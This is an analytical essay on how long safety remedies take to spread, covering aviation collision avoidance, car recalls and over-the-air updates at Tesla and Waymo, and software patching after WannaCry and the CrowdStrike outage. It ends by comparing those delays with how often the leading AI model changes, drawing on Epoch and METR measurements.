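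On 29 January 2025 an Army Black Hawk helicopter and an American Airlines regional jet collided near Washington's Reagan National Airport, killing 67 people. Funk (2026), in *Congress agrees on civilian plane locator mandate*, reports that the helicopter was on a training flight with ADS-B Out switched off because of security concerns. The jet had TCAS, but TCAS gives no instructions to climb or descend within 1,000 feet of the ground, and the aircraft collided at about 300 feet. The NTSB concluded that ADS-B In on the jet could have prevented the crash. It could have shown the helicopter even though the helicopter wasn't broadcasting, because ground stations relay the positions of many aircraft that controllers can see on radar.

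In December 2025 the Senate unanimously passed the ROTOR Act, which would require ADS-B In. The Pentagon then withdrew its support, citing cost and security. In February 2026 the House voted 264 to 133 for the bill, one vote short of the two-thirds needed under its fast-track procedure. In April the House passed its own version, the ALERT Act, by 396 to 10. The ALERT Act would give the armed forces until 2031 to install collision-prevention equipment and would exempt fighters, bombers and some other aircraft. According to CBS News' *House passes aviation safety bill in response to deadly midair collision*, the victims' families warned that the technology the bill relied on was not ready to install, so the industry would ask for waivers and Congress would face pressure to delay.

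On 17 November 2026 the leaders of the two transportation committees announced an agreement in principle to require ADS-B In on aircraft that must have ADS-B Out (Walsh, 2026, *Lawmakers Reach Deal on ADS-B In Mandate*). The pilots' union wants receivers built into the cockpit, with visual and audible alerts, rather than portable ones. Built-in receivers would protect crews better but probably take longer to install. In early December AVweb's *Army Delays Resumption of Helicopter Flights Near DCA* reported that lawmakers had still not settled the rules for military aircraft. Even if Congress passes the bill by the end of the year, as its sponsors hope, the law will come 18 years after the first recommendation, and operators will then need time to install the equipment.

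### Why some stages went faster than others

Uptake was quick mainly because airlines are few and already closely supervised. In 1986 they had about 3,000 aircraft and expected to pay about $300 million in total for TCAS, less than a dollar for each of the 345 million passengers they carried annually. Regulators can also ground any aircraft that lacks the equipment, or an entire model, as they did with the Boeing 737 MAX. A government that required every car owner to add an airbag would have to deal with tens of millions of people, many of whose cars are worth little more than the installation would cost.

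Evidence about hazards also comes faster in aviation than it did on the roads. After an airline crash, the NTSB sends a team to find the causes, then publishes recommendations. Because the NTSB does not write the rules, it has no reason to defend them. But the FAA can reject its advice, as it did with ADS-B In. The advice tends to become law when a crash draws Congress's attention. Congress cited the number of near collisions as a reason for the 1987 law, but passed it only after the Cerritos collision.

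Aviation was slow to find remedies that different operators had to share. A terrain warning system works even if only one airline installs it, so the FAA could require it within weeks of a crash. Collision avoidance needs common radio signals and compatible instructions, and foreign airlines asked the FAA to wait for an international standard before imposing its rule on them. Even the simple change after the Überlingen collision had to go through American and European committees, because a revised TCAS has to work with every older version still in use.

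## Can software updates sent to cars remove the delay?

A car maker can change how a car behaves by sending it new software wirelessly, without a workshop visit. These over-the-air updates can reach most affected cars within months, while new safety equipment takes decades to spread through the fleet. But they correct only faults that software can fix, and they do little to shorten the time needed to gather evidence about either the hazard or the fix.

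### What happens in an ordinary recall

A recall begins when a manufacturer or NHTSA decides that a vehicle has a safety defect or breaks a federal standard. The manufacturer sends the agency a report on the fault and its plan for a free repair, and must write to owners within 60 days. If the repair isn't ready, the manufacturer sends an interim letter, then a second letter when the repair is available. The owner then has to take the car to a dealer. NHTSA processed 1,000 recalls in 2023, covering more than 39 million vehicles and pieces of equipment.

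Many owners never take their recalled vehicles in for repair. NHTSA's *Report on Vehicle Safety Recall Completion Rates* (2025) covers 3,297 recalls of cars and light trucks from 2010 to 2022. Major manufacturers had repaired 61% of the recalled vehicles by the fifth quarter after the repair became available. The yearly figure ranged from 52% for recalls issued in 2015 to 69% for those issued in 2022. These rates leave out vehicles that manufacturers reported as scrapped, stolen or exported, and the agency can't check the manufacturers' counts.

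Owners are much less likely to respond if they have to wait. When manufacturers announced a repair within 60 days, they fixed roughly 80% of the vehicles, compared with roughly 50% when owners waited a year or more. Some of that gap is probably due to the cars' age, since some of the longest waits were in recalls of old cars. When the oldest vehicle in a recall was no more than three years old, 84% were repaired. For older vehicles, the agency's table gives 34% at four to nine years and 63% at ten years or more, which contradicts the agency's finding that the rate falls with age. The two rows are probably swapped. Newer cars are repaired more often partly because owners bring them to dealers for warranty work and dealers still know who owns them.

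A software update could not have fixed Takata's airbag inflators, which could explode and throw metal fragments at a car's occupants. Years of heat and humidity made the inflators more dangerous, and some of the recalled cars were 20 years old. Suppliers couldn't make replacement parts fast enough, so NHTSA set up a programme that sent parts first to the cars at highest risk. Nearly 16 million potentially defective airbags remained in cars in July 2020, five years after the recall order, according to the Congressional Research Service (2020). Mercedes-Benz had repaired only 12% of its Takata vehicles by the fifth quarter of the recall, compared with 70% in its other recalls. Completion rates have improved considerably since 2018, after more outreach and incentives for owners, but NHTSA was still overseeing the recalls in 2025.

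### What an update can change

Software controls when a warning sounds, when a driver-assistance feature will switch on, and how hard the car brakes or steers by itself. A manufacturer can change any of these remotely if the car has a wireless connection and the relevant computer was designed to accept updates that way. Many older cars have no connection, and some newer ones can receive new maps wirelessly but not new braking software.

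Software can sometimes protect a physical part as well. Some 2023 Teslas lost power steering because excess voltage damaged a circuit board, and the company changed the software to prevent the overload. An update like this can't repair a board that has already failed.

Manufacturers usually send an update to a small group of cars first and widen the release if nothing goes wrong. Each car checks that the file came from its maker, installs it while parked, and reports which version it is running. The manufacturer therefore knows which cars have the fix, but not yet whether the fix prevents crashes. NHTSA officials told GAO for a 2024 review that they were seeing a growing number of recalls that manufacturers could carry out with these updates.

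### Tesla's Autopilot recall

Tesla's Autopilot keeps a car in its lane and at a set distance from the car ahead, but the driver must watch the road and be ready to take over. NHTSA opened an investigation on 13 August 2021, after eleven incidents involving stationary emergency vehicles and Teslas with the steering feature on. It moved to a deeper analysis in June 2022 and examined 956 crashes in all.

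NHTSA's *Autopilot System Driver Controls* (2024) excludes 489 of the 956 crashes investigated because there was too little data, another driver was at fault, Autopilot was off, or the crash was unrelated. It divides the other 467 into three groups. In 211, the car hit something that an attentive driver had time to avoid or hit less hard. In 145, it left a slippery road, and in 111, it left the road after the driver accidentally switched off the automatic steering. Foreseeable driver misuse apparently played a role in at least 13 fatal crashes. The agency concluded that Autopilot encouraged drivers to trust it but did too little to keep them attentive.

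According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 23V-838* (2023), which Tesla filed, the company and the agency began discussing the agency's tentative conclusions and possible remedies on 16 October 2023. On 5 December Tesla agreed to recall 2,031,220 cars, although it didn't accept the agency's analysis. It put new software into cars on the production line two days later, and planned to start sending it to cars on the road on or shortly after 12 December. The investigation had taken about 26 months before the talks began, and the talks took another seven weeks.

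Most cars then had the update within a few months, according to NHTSA's *Recall Quarterly Report 23V838* (2026):

| End of quarter | Cars with the update | Share of recalled cars |
|---|---|---|
| March 2024 | 1,821,966 | 89.7% |
| June 2024 | 1,917,593 | 94.4% |
| September 2024 | 1,982,431 | 97.6% |
| December 2024 | 1,993,517 | 98.1% |
| March 2025 | 1,998,849 | 98.4% |
| December 2025 | 2,007,492 | 98.8% |

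Tesla began releasing the update within days of the agreement, but more than 200,000 cars still lacked it at the end of March 2024. Tesla had planned from the start to update some cars later than others. A second large Tesla recall, for software that could miss an unlatched bonnet, had reached 99.3% of affected cars by mid-2026, according to NHTSA's *Recall Quarterly Report 24V554* (2026).

At the fifth quarter, the Autopilot recall had a completion rate of 98.4%, compared with the 61% average. Tesla's cars are newer than average, which explains part of the difference, but recalls of cars up to three years old still averaged only 84%. Tesla also reported no scrapped cars, although some of the two million must have been scrapped, so the completion rate among cars still in use is probably higher.

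If owners in an ordinary recall bring in their cars at a steady pace until 61% have done so after 15 months, the average car spends about 10 of those months without the repair. If Tesla's update also reached cars at a steady pace within each quarter, its average car spent about two and a half months without it. Sending the fix wirelessly therefore saved nearly eight months per car over that period. That is a large gain, but the investigation and the talks had already taken 28 months.

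### Did the update work?

NHTSA closed the Autopilot investigation on 25 April 2024 and opened a new one the same day. NHTSA's *Recall 23V838 Remedy Effectiveness* (2024) describes the new investigation. The agency had found 20 crashes among cars that already had the update, spread over all three groups. NHTSA's *Information Request ID RQ24009* (2024), a letter to Tesla, explains its other doubts. With the cabin camera covered, its testers found no difference in when the warnings began before and after the update. One part of the remedy let drivers start Autopilot with a single pull of the stalk instead of two, so that accidentally turning the wheel would switch off the whole system and slow the car noticeably. Owners of recalled cars had to turn this setting on themselves and could turn it off, even while driving.

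Twenty crashes don't show that the update failed, because an update could prevent half of all crashes and still leave twenty. Judging it requires comparing crashes per mile before and after the update, and NHTSA asked Tesla for weekly mileage with and without it. More than two years after opening the inquiry, the agency does not appear to have published a result.

The engineer Steven Shladover thinks Tesla chose a weak remedy. In Scientific American's *We Need Smarter Driverless Vehicle Regulations*, he argues that simple changes could have checked where drivers were looking and confined Autopilot to the motorways it was designed for, but that Tesla refused to make them and only added warnings. This is slightly unfair, because the update also suspended Autopilot for a week for drivers who repeatedly ignored the warnings. But it still let drivers use Autopilot on other roads, which NHTSA had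 also objected to. Tesla could have sent out a stricter limit just as quickly, so speed doesn't explain the weak remedy.

Some fixes sent as updates seem to work. According to Quartz (2026) and The EV Report, owners' complaints about Tesla's power steering fell after a software update, and NHTSA closed its investigation of about 376,000 cars in June 2026. The version number suggests Tesla sent the fix in autumn 2023, more than a year before it announced the recall in early 2025. In such cases, the recall date makes the delay look longer than it was.

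### Waymo and the school buses

A robotaxi company can move faster still, because it owns every car and has no owners to notify. Waymo's cars began to drive past stopped school buses in autumn 2025, which is illegal when the bus has its red lights flashing to protect children crossing the road. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) sets out the sequence:

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
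| 20 August 2025 | Waymo releases new driving software |
| Mid-September | The software reaches most of the fleet |
| 22 September | First known case of a car driving on too soon |
| 30 October | Waymo's safety committee approves a fix |
| 5 to 17 November | Waymo updates all 3,067 cars in stages |
| 2 December | Waymo decides to hold a recall |
| 10 December | Waymo files its recall report |

Eight weeks passed between the first known case and the last updated car. Waymo spent more than five of those weeks noticing the pattern, finding the cause and writing the fix, and less than three testing it and sending it out.

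The August software had introduced the fault by changing how Waymo's cars predicted what other road users would do. The cars already had a rule against blocking priority vehicles such as buses. After the change, a car waiting behind a school bus could calculate that it was in the way and drive on. Waymo reported 12 traffic citations and no collisions.

Waymo's fix was incomplete. Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025) reports that the school district in Austin, Texas, told NHTSA of five more incidents in November, after Waymo said it had updated the software. The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* reports that the agency opened an inquiry in November 2026 into whether the remedy had worked, because most of the incidents had happened after it. Waymo replied that it had received no citations since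 March 2026. If so, the full delay was closer to six months than to eight weeks. The incidents may have continued because Waymo corrected the mistake it had found while its cars were also passing buses for other reasons.

On 20 April 2026, an empty Waymo car detected floodwater on a road with a 40-mile-an-hour limit, slowed down and drove in. The same day, Waymo changed its maps and weather rules to keep all 3,791 cars away from fast roads likely to flood. It decided on a recall four days later, but was still working on a permanent fix when it filed NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026) in May. The recall covers software going back to March 2022, so the weakness may have been present for four years before anyone noticed it. This kind of stopgap is much easier for a taxi fleet, because private owners would be unlikely to accept a car that would not drive in heavy rain.

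### Faults that arrive with the update

An update can spread a new fault as quickly as it spreads a repair. Releasing it in stages helps with common faults but catches rare ones late. If a car mishandles one school bus in a thousand, the first group of cars must encounter about 3,000 buses to have a 95% chance of revealing the fault, by the rule of three. Waymo's fault went uncaught during the roughly four weeks between the first release and wide use.

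Updates can also change a car without the driver realising. Tesla planned to post its recall letters on 10 February 2024, two months after the first cars were due to get the new software. It later changed one of the recall remedies, adjusting how closely Autopilot monitored drivers just after they switched it on. NHTSA also asked why Tesla had left two other updates out of the recall, which were meant to reduce crashes on wet roads and in turning lanes. A regulator who judges a remedy by the version in the original report may therefore be judging software that the cars no longer run.

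Asking for the driver's consent doesn't solve this. Owners may never turn on an optional change, as with the single pull of the stalk, while a mandatory one may surprise them on the road. Clear notice before the first drive would help with surprise, but not with drivers who want to avoid the safeguard, as many did with the 1974 ignition interlock.

### Does easy repair encourage early release?

If a company can correct its mistakes cheaply after selling a product, it has less reason to find them beforehand. Shladover criticises companies for bringing a culture of "moving fast and breaking things" to cars. Peltzman argued that drivers respond to safer cars by taking more risks, and manufacturers may similarly respond to software updates by testing less. In both cases, the question is how much of the safety benefit this offsets.

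The harm from faults depends on how many there are, how many people each one hurts per day, and how many days each stays in the cars. Those days include the investigation, which updates barely shorten. In the Autopilot case, on the estimate above, the update cut the average time from the opening of the investigation to the repair from about 38 months to about 30. With that reduction, about a quarter more faults, if equally dangerous, would cancel the gain. If updates cut the time by three-quarters, manufacturers could release four times as many faults as before without leaving the public worse off.

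Nobody seems to have measured whether manufacturers release software earlier because they can repair it remotely. Waymo may have done so, as it issued at least four recalls between May 2025 and July 2026, over barriers, school buses, floods and motorway construction zones. But a company that reports its faults readily will also have more recalls, and Waymo issued the school-bus recall even though no collision had occurred. It issued the barrier recall in May 2025, four months after it had finished updating the cars. Shladover's other example is Cruise, a robotaxi company that lost its permission to run driverless taxis in San Francisco after failing to report fully how one of its cars had dragged an injured person. That case is better evidence of poor reporting than of early release.

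## Why do software fixes stay uninstalled?

Waymo could update its whole fleet in two weeks because it owned every car and wrote the software. A hospital or a bank runs programs from hundreds of suppliers, and its own staff have to install many of the fixes. Some of the computers that need a patch still don't have it months after the supplier publishes it.

Usually, a researcher finds a security flaw and reports it privately to the software's maker, which writes a patch and publishes it with a notice describing the flaw. Each customer then has to find out which of its machines have the flaw, test the patch and install it. In the safety learning loop, the published patch is the remedy and the customer's steps are uptake. The notice also tells attackers that the flaw exists, so customers need to install the patch before attackers use the flaw. Sometimes attackers find a flaw first, and one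 they use before there is a patch is called a zero-day.

Only some users must install fixes. In November 2021 the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) began a public catalogue of flaws that attackers are known to have used. It ordered federal civilian agencies to fix each one by a set date, usually within weeks, but private companies have no such general duty.

### WannaCry

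The WannaCry outbreak of May 2017 shows how much harm a flaw can do after the software's maker has released a fix. WannaCry was malicious software that locked the files on a computer and demanded payment. It spread between Windows machines that lacked one patch.

| Date | Event | Days since the patch |
|---|---|---|
| 14 March 2017 | Microsoft publishes the patch | 0 |
| 17 March | The English health service's IT body tells hospitals to install it | 3 |
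| 14 April | A group of hackers publishes a tool that exploits the flaw | 31 |
| 12 May | WannaCry breaks out | 59 |
| 27 June | NotPetya, a more destructive program, uses the same flaw | 105 |

WannaCry hit more than 200,000 computers in about 150 countries. Britain's National Audit Office found that it had disrupted at least 80 of England's 236 hospital trusts and nearly 600 family doctors' practices. The health service estimated that hospitals had cancelled more than 19,000 appointments.

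The security company Kaspersky found that about 98% of the infected computers it could see in the WannaCry outbreak ran Windows 7, whose owners had been able to get the patch for 59 days before the attack. People often blame Windows XP, which Microsoft had stopped supporting in 2014 and for which it released a free patch only after the outbreak began. Inspectors had assessed the computer security of 88 English NHS trusts before the attack, and none had passed.

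The longest delay in fixing the flaw that WannaCry exploited probably came before the patch. According to press reports, the US National Security Agency had used the flaw for spying for more than five years and warned Microsoft only when it feared that its tool had been stolen. Some computers then went unpatched for a long time. In August 2018, about 17 months after the patch came out, a variant of WannaCry stopped production at TSMC, the Taiwanese chip maker.

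### How many known flaws do organisations fix?

The American telecoms company Verizon studies data breaches every year. Its *2026 DBIR Executive Summary* (2026) reports that 31% of breaches began with attackers exploiting a software flaw, making this the most common way in for the first time. The share was 20% the year before, according to CyberScoop's *Attackers hit vulnerabilities hard last year, making exploits the top entry point*.

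Verizon also measured how more than 13,000 organisations dealt with the flaws in CISA's catalogue:

| | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Fully fixed | 38% | 26% |
| Partly fixed | 50% | 58% |
| Not fixed at all | 12% | 16% |
| Median time to a full fix | 32 days | 43 days |
| Listed flaws facing the median organisation | 11 | 16 |

The 2025 split comes from CPO Magazine's *Vulnerability Exploitation Leaps Ahead of Stolen Credentials as #1 Initial Breach Cause* (2026). For 2024, the 12% comes from Zafran's *Patches take weeks, exploits take hours* (2026), and the 50% is the remainder.

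"Partly fixed" apparently means that an organisation patched some of its affected machines and left others, so the 26% understates how many machines were safe. Qualys, the security company that supplied Verizon with the patching records, counts each flaw on each machine separately. Its *The Broken Physics of Remediation* (2026) reports that organisations had closed 91.1% of these cases by the end of the 2025 period, which is compatible with the 26%. If each machine has a 91.1% chance of getting a patch, independently of the others, an organisation with 14 affected machines has only a 27% chance of patching them all. In practice, organisations tend to patch machines together, which raises that chance, but many have far more than 14 affected machines, which lowers it.

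### How a 43-day median fits with a 26% completion rate

The median of 43 days probably covers only the flaws that organisations fully fixed, because they fully fixed only 26% of all flaws and so never reached half. On that reading, they fully fixed 13 of every 100 flaws within 43 days. The other 87 were still at least partly open on day 43, and organisations fully fixed 13 of those later. The year before, they had fully fixed 19 of every 100 within 32 days, so they slowed down more than the eleven-day rise in the median suggests.

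A median fix time and a completion rate can also differ because they count different things. Verizon looked at suppliers whose cloud accounts lacked a proper second login check. Half of these gaps were closed within a month, but only 23% of the suppliers had closed all of theirs. A supplier that closes nine of its ten gaps improves the first figure but not the second.

Survival curves include the cases that are still open. Medical researchers developed them to plot the share of patients still alive at each point after a diagnosis. For patches, the curve S(t) is the share of cases still open t days after counting begins. The median is the day the curve crosses 50%, and a curve that levels off above 50% has no median.

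The standard method also handles cases that researchers could watch for only part of the time. Suppose ten machines have a flaw and two get the patch in the first week, so the curve showing the share still unpatched falls to 80%. Three others entered the study a week before it ended, so their second week is unknown. Of the five that remain, one gets the patch in the second week, and the curve falls by a fifth, from 80% to 64%. Counting three patched machines out of ten would give 70%, because that treats the three unobserved machines as unpatched.

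Qualys uses a simpler version, the share of the original cases still open at each date. It warns that flaws listed late in a period may make the end of the curve look slightly better than it is. Its clock starts when CISA lists the flaw, and each year runs from November to October:

| Year ending October | Cases (millions) | Open after 7 days | After 28 days | After 91 days | After 364 days |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
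| 2022 | 68.7 | 61.5% | 44.6% | 32.4% | 18.0% |
| 2023 | 120.8 | 70.7% | 34.8% | 19.4% | 7.3% |
| 2024 | 295.8 | 60.0% | 27.0% | 14.6% | 5.1% |
| 2025 | 527.3 | 68.1% | 35.0% | 20.6% | 9.0% |

WannaCry began spreading 59 days after Microsoft released a patch for the flaw it exploited. At the 2025 pace of patching, roughly a quarter of affected machines would still be vulnerable 59 days after CISA listed a flaw, even though organisations have special reason to fix the flaws it lists.

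In Qualys's data, much of the decline in patching from 2024 to 2025 came from organisations patching less often before CISA listed a flaw. On the day of listing, about 80% of the affected machines were unpatched in 2024 and about 86% in 2025, and that rise accounts for roughly two-thirds of the extra cases still open a week later. Qualys argues that its customers worked as fast in 2025 as in 2024 but had more to do, because the median time from detecting a flaw to closing it stayed at nine days. That is weak evidence, since the median leaves out every case that nobody closed, a fault that Qualys itself finds in such figures.

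### What holds up the installation

Verizon mainly blames the number of flaws, according to Help Net Security's *Verizon DBIR* (2026). Even sixteen a year can be a lot of work, because each may affect thousands of machines and the same staff have to deal with all the flaws outside CISA's catalogue. Qualys counts 48,172 newly published flaws in 2025, or about 132 a day. Only 357 of them could be exploited remotely, had working attack code and were in use by attackers. Staff can't be sure which ones those will be on the day they are published. Qualys sells automated patching, so it benefits from the idea that people can't keep up. Its records also grew partly because it covered more organisations, though it says this was a minor factor.

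Testing and downtime explain why some machines wait much longer than others for patches. According to Qualys, half of the cases on laptops and desktop computers closed in under 14 days. The median was 232 days for one flaw in the software that runs Cisco's network equipment and 125 days for one in WebLogic, which runs business applications. Restarting a router can cut off everybody who depends on it, so organisations wait for scheduled maintenance hours. If maintenance is scheduled every 30 days and testing takes 14 days, a patch released at a random time waits 29 days on average, even if nobody is careless.

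Staff also can't patch equipment they don't know they have. In December 2021 researchers disclosed Log4Shell, a flaw in a small logging component that programmers built into thousands of products. Collin Hogue-Spears of Black Duck, a software security company, told CPO Magazine that the obstacle was finding every copy, not speed. Qualys's records for a similar flaw, Spring4Shell, are consistent with this. The median case closed in 49 days but the average was 266, so a minority of machines must have waited a very long time. Qualys mentions forgotten servers among the causes, but its records don't distinguish them from machines that staff had decided to leave until later.

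Unsupported products may have no patch. The owner can replace the machine or keep it off the network, but may be unable to do either if it controls a laboratory instrument that still works. CPO Magazine suggests that conflicts with old systems explain some of the partly fixed flaws in Verizon's study.

Some owners need a supplier to act first. A hospital often can't alter the Windows computer inside a scanner until the scanner's maker approves the change. WannaCry affected about 1,220 pieces of diagnostic equipment in English hospitals. Suppliers' own systems are also a growing problem. Verizon found that third parties were involved in 48% of breaches, 60% more than in the previous edition of its report. Suppliers took almost eight months to correct half of the weak passwords and wrongly set permissions in their cloud accounts.

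### Software that updates itself

Automatic updating removes most of these steps. In 2009 Thomas Duebendorfer of Google and Stefan Frei of ETH Zurich used Google's server logs to see which browser versions people were running. Chrome updated itself without asking, and three weeks after a new release 97% of its active users had it. The figure was 85% for Firefox, which asked users first, and 24% for Opera, which made them install the program again. The people who chose each browser may have differed, but that is unlikely to explain so wide a gap.

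Phones are slower to update, at least for large yearly upgrades. Apple reported in January 2025 that 68% of all iPhones were running the system it had released four months earlier. Android phones usually take longer because the manufacturer has to adapt Google's release first.

Browser updates succeed partly because a browser restarts in seconds and few other programs depend on it, which is not true of a hospital's patient records system. Still, these results cast doubt on how widely one of Verizon's conclusions applies. Its analysts found that organisations at their best fix only 30% to 40% of cases within a week of detecting them, and suggested that this might be a "speed of light" for patching. IT Brew's *By the numbers* quotes Alex Pinto, the study's lead author, as saying that "patch faster" is no longer an argument because it is impossible. That may be true where people approve and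 schedule each patch, but browser updates exceeded this rate long ago.

### The CrowdStrike failure

Installing updates immediately can also be dangerous. CrowdStrike sells software that detects attacks on companies' computers, and it often sends out new detection data. At 04:09 UTC on 19 July 2024, it released a faulty file that crashed the Windows computers that loaded it. CrowdStrike withdrew the file 78 minutes later, but by then it had disabled about 8.5 million machines, or less than 1% of all Windows computers, according to Microsoft. Staff had to repair many of them by hand because machines that kept crashing could not reliably download the correction. Delta Air Lines cancelled about 7,000 flights over five days.

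CrowdStrike already released its main program in stages and let customers stay a version or two behind. It didn't do this for the detection files, which it considered urgent, and a bug in its checking software let the bad file through. A staged release would have caught the fault easily because the file crashed nearly every machine that received it, whereas Waymo's school-bus error appeared only in an unusual situation. If CrowdStrike had first sent the file to 1% of those machines and waited an hour, about 85,000 would have crashed instead of about 8.5 million.

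The failure disabled roughly forty times as many computers as WannaCry, but it didn't destroy or steal their data, and nearly all the machines of CrowdStrike's customers were running again within about ten days. It strongly supports releasing updates in stages. It gives little reason to go back to installing them by hand, since an hour's wait is short compared with the 43 days in Verizon's study.

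### Attackers' head start

The security company Mandiant, now part of Google, estimates that the average time between a patch and the first known attack on the flaw fell from 63 days for flaws exploited in 2018 and 2019 to 32 days in 2021 and 2022, and to five days in 2023. Qualys cites Mandiant's later figures as minus one day in 2024 and minus seven in 2025, meaning that, on average, the first known attack came before the patch.

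Patching can still prevent attacks when the average time from patch to attack is negative. If attackers exploit three flaws 30 days before the patch, 2 days after it and 7 days after it, the average is minus seven days, although two of the three attacks came after the patch. The figures cover only flaws that attackers used, which are under 1% of those published. Qualys had full timelines for 52 of these and found that attackers had used half before the flaw became public, though it says the 52 probably lean towards well-known cases.

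Even a zero-day does much of its harm after publication. Attackers were using Follina, a flaw in a Windows support tool, 30 days before Microsoft disclosed it in 2022. Qualys calculated an average organisation's exposure by multiplying the number of affected machines by the days each stayed vulnerable, which came to about 33,000 machine-days. About 12,000 of these came before disclosure, when nobody could have installed a patch. The other 21,000, or 64%, came afterwards. In the later months, criminal gangs joined the state-backed groups that had used the flaw first.

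### Will AI find flaws faster than people can fix them?

Verizon's press release *Vulnerability exploitation top breach entry point, 2026 industry-wide DBIR finds* (2026) claims that AI is cutting the time attackers need to exploit a flaw from months to hours. The study it announces can't show this for the newest models, because its data end in October 2025. Computer Weekly's *Vulnerability exploitation now primary origin of data breaches* points out that Verizon had largely compiled the report before Anthropic released Claude Mythos, a model unusually good at finding flaws. Mandiant's average time to exploitation had also fallen to five days by 2023, before AI tools were likely to have helped much. In Verizon's data, under 2.5% of the malicious software that attackers wrote with AI used uncommon techniques.

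There is better evidence that reports are piling up. The Center for Internet Security's *Security Stagflation* describes a surge in reported flaws while the capacity to fix them stays flat. It lists two programmes that paid people to report flaws as having closed because of the backlog: one for the data-transfer tool cURL, and HackerOne's Internet Bug Bounty. Real flaws may not have surged as much, because AI also makes it easy to write a plausible report of a flaw that doesn't exist. But someone has to check each report, and for free software that person is often a volunteer.

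A backlog builds up when flaws are reported faster than an organisation can fix them. An organisation that can fix 16 flaws a year but receives reports of 24 falls behind by eight a year. After two years the backlog is a year's work, so a new flaw that takes its turn waits a year. Staff can fix the most dangerous flaws first, but the others then wait longer.

However, counting flaws may overstate the extra work for customers, because a maker can put dozens of fixes into one update. In April 2026 Anthropic announced Project Glasswing, which gives selected software makers and other defenders early use of its model so that they can find flaws before attackers do. If the makers bundle the resulting patches, customers whose software updates itself may hardly notice the increase. A hospital that tests every update and waits for a maintenance night will notice, because each fix in the bundle could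 break something. Attackers are already using AI to look for flaws too. IT Brew reports that Google has identified the first criminal group believed to have used AI to develop a zero-day attack.

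## How does the pace of AI releases compare with these delays?

The most capable AI model is now typically overtaken after about seven weeks. At that pace, the lead would have changed more than 200 times between the first airbag proposal and the airbag requirement. The pace matters for safety only when a new model changes the hazard or defeats the countermeasure, as some models do.

### How often the leading model changes

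Epoch AI's *Epoch Capabilities Index* combines many benchmarks, or standard tests, into a single scale for comparing AI models. OpenAI's GPT-4 led the index for about a year after its release in March 2023. Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus overtook it in February 2024. The Decoder, a technology news site, counted 17 changes of lead between then and mid-2026. The median stay at the top was about seven weeks. OpenAI's o1 had the longest stay since GPT-4, at just over three months.

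The most recent lead lasted a similar time, a little over nine weeks. Jaeho Lee reports in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* that GPT-6 Astra took the lead for OpenAI in September 2026 with 166 points, two ahead of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1. Epoch recalculates its scores as results come in, and now gives Astra 169. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) report in *The Epoch Brief* that Claude Fable 5.2 passed Astra on 9 November with 174.

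Companies release models far more often than the top-ranked model changes. TecAdmin's *November 2026 AI Models* (2026) lists eight new models from four companies between 9 and 18 November. One of them, GPT-6.2 Astra, ranked second to Fable 5.2 on Artificial Analysis' Intelligence Index (*OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index*, 2026).

Some changes of lead are too small to mean much. Epoch AI gave a 72% probability that GPT-6 Astra was more capable than Claude Opus 5.5. Epoch also warns that developers can tune their models to do well on particular tests. The count of 17 may therefore include a few changes that never happened.

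### How fast the models improve

METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, measures progress by the length of task a model can complete. Its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that a model with a 50% time horizon of two hours should succeed about half the time at tasks that take a human expert two hours. Most of METR's test tasks involve programming, machine learning or computer security.

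In January 2026 METR (2026) estimated how long the horizon takes to double. The answer depends heavily on which models it includes:

| Models included | Doubling time | Growth in a year |
|---|---|---|
| All since 2019 | 196 days | 3.6 times |
| Since 2023 | 131 days | 6.9 times |
| Since 2024 | 89 days | 17 times |

In March 2026, METR corrected a modelling mistake that had inflated the results of recent models, so the shorter doubling times are probably slightly too short.

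The measure is also reaching its limit. Timothy B. Lee (2026), in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, notes that METR estimated the horizon of Claude Opus 4.6 at 12 hours, with a confidence interval of 5 to 66 hours. METR calls any value above 16 hours unreliable because the best models fail too few of its tasks.

METR's staff also spent eleven weeks at Anthropic in 2026 studying the company's internal data. They found that its models' benchmark scores had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* When they included every developer's models, the figure was 1.4, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). Outsiders can't fully check the conclusion because Anthropic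 removed most of the evidence that the staff had found most informative, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026).

Ramez Naam argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that benchmarks exaggerate what models can do at work. Internal data suggest that models succeed 80% of the time at research tasks lasting about 9 minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI. Estimates based on benchmarks are 33 times longer than the OpenAI figure. Part of the gap comes from measuring task length differently, because METR times people who are new to a project, and somebody who knows it well may be up to ten times faster. Naam also finds that the OpenAI figure grew much more slowly between June and October than the forecasts implied. This is a stronger objection, but it rests on a few months of data and his own adjustments.

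A third measure of pace is how soon a capability spreads beyond the company that first built it. Anyone can download the parameters of an open-weight model, the numbers that determine how it behaves. *Open models lag state-of-the-art closed models by 4 months* (Edwards and Emberson, 2026) found that since January 2026 the best open-weight models had trailed the best closed ones by four months on average, compared with three months in an earlier analysis.

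This lag sets a deadline for some countermeasures. A company can add a safeguard to a model that runs on its own computers, as Waymo can update its own cars, but nobody can recall copies that people have downloaded. If a safeguard works only while the developer controls the model, other people have about four months to prepare for the same capability without that safeguard.

### The ratio

We can compare these delays with the pace of AI by dividing the length of a safety learning loop, L, by the release interval, I:

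R = L / I

The release interval is the time it takes for a new model to surpass the leading one, currently about seven weeks. The ratio is the delay divided by this interval, which gives the number of times the lead would change, at the present pace, before people had the remedy.

| Case | Period measured | Length | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Collision avoidance in aircraft | Grand Canyon collision (1956) to the last airliner covered by the rule (1993) | 37½ years | 280 |
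| Airbags | First federal notice (1969) to requirement in all new cars and light trucks (1998) | 29 years | 216 |
| Automatic emergency braking | First model year on sale (2006) to the present deadline (2029) | About 23 years | 171 |
| Tesla's Autopilot recall | Start of the investigation (August 2021) to nine in ten cars updated (March 2024) | 31½ months | 20 |
| Software patch | Median time for an organisation to fix a flaw fully | 43 days | 0.9 |

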